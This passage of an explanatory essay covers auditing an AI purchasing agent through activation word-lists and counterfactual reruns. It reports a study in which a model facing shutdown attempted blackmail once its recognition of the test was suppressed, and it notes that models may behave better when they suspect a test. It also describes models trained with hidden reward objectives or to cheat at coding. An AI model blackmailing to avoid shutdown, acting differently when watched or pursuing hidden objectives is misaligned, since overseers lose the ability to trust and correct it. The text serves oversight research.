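Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read a model's activations as lists of words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, their method finds the internal pattern that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. The method can then rank the words the model is disposed to write at a given moment in a run, including words it never writes.

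One of their cases resembles the declined offer. During a test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results that accused Anthropic of misconduct, and it left them out of its answer without saying so. The words that ranked highly while it processed those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". If a purchasing agent silently dropped the $9 offer because the page looked like a scam, it might leave a similar trace, but the order log would be the same as if it had never noticed the price.

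Gurnee and colleagues also tried the method on two models with planted faults. In the model from Marks and colleagues' game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. In a model trained to cheat at programming, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared at the start of ordinary coding tasks. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. Most of the other top words in the first model were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor who did not know the objective might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

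A list of words also has no grammar to show how the words relate. If "late", "supplier" and "reject" all ranked highly when the agent declined the offer, the manager couldn't tell whether the agent declined because of the delay or had merely noticed it. Gurnee and colleagues add that some lists make no sense to anyone, and that a well-practised behaviour may not show up in them.

A recording of a model's internals can show that the pattern for a word is present, but not whether it affects behaviour. To test that, researchers can remove the pattern and run the model again. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Recognising the scenario as artificial was therefore one cause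 of its good behaviour, though evidently not the only one, since it still declined in the other 167 runs.

### Running the purchase again

The same approach works without access to internals, by changing what the agent sees. Chen and colleagues, for example, knew that a hint had affected an answer because the answer changed when they added the hint, regardless of what the chain of thought contained.

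Suppose the agent's reasoning on the filter order includes the sentence "six weeks is too slow". The saved page can confirm that the supplier quoted six weeks, and the stock report can confirm that the hospital would have run out by then. This makes it a good reason, but the agent might have declined anyway. To find out, engineers can start copies of the agent from the moment before it declined, with one thing changed each time. In a hypothetical set of results, they run 20 copies of each version:

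| Change | Copies that accept the $9 offer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 |
| Delivery takes two days | 18 of 20 |
| The offer comes from a familiar supplier | 2 of 20 |
| All hidden text removed from the page | 1 of 20 |

These results would support the written reason and count against the two rival explanations. If the third row had shown 18 acceptances and the second row 2, the sentence about delivery would look like an excuse.

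A copy of the agent doesn't remember the first run unless someone gives it that information. A purchasing clerk, by contrast, knows how the order turned out and could only guess whether she would have accepted a faster delivery.

Reruns can still mislead. Small differences mean little, since chance alone could easily produce 8 acceptances out of 20 in one version and 12 in another. Changing one thing at a time can also miss the agent's reasons if it had two and each was sufficient. If the filter was late and also the wrong size, correcting either fault alone would leave the agent declining, and the engineers might conclude that neither mattered. They would have to correct both in the same run to see the effect.

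An edited record may also look wrong to the agent. If the page promises delivery in two days but an earlier email from the supplier mentions six weeks, the agent may react to the contradiction. It may also recognise the rerun as a test and behave better than it did on the real task, as the blackmail experiment suggests it could. More realistic material helps somewhat. When Anthropic gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code for building tests, its tests won 32.8% of comparisons for realism, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which models cheated didn't change significantly. A rerun of the filter order has an advantage because nearly everything in it comes from a real purchase. The advantage shrinks if the agent writes to the supplier after the change, since someone then has to invent the reply.

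Even a clean result shows only what the agent responded to, which may not be a motive. If copies accept the $9 offer as soon as it carries a familiar name, the agent favours familiar suppliers. It might do so because it expects them to be reliable or because its training rewarded orders that drew no queries. The engineers could test the first explanation by adding a notice that new suppliers are reliable and seeing whether the preference disappears. If the preference remains, it may be a habit, and the explanation for it would be in the vendor's training records rather than in anything the agent read or wrote that day.

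All of this depends on what the hospital and its vendor have kept. The engineers need the same version of the model, its instructions and memory, and every page it had opened. Usually only the vendor can record activations or keep an old model running. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors can generally query a model before its release but not look inside it. If the vendor has retired the model by the time the filters start to fail, the hospital can rerun the purchase only on the successor model, which may accept the $9 offer or decline it for a different reason.
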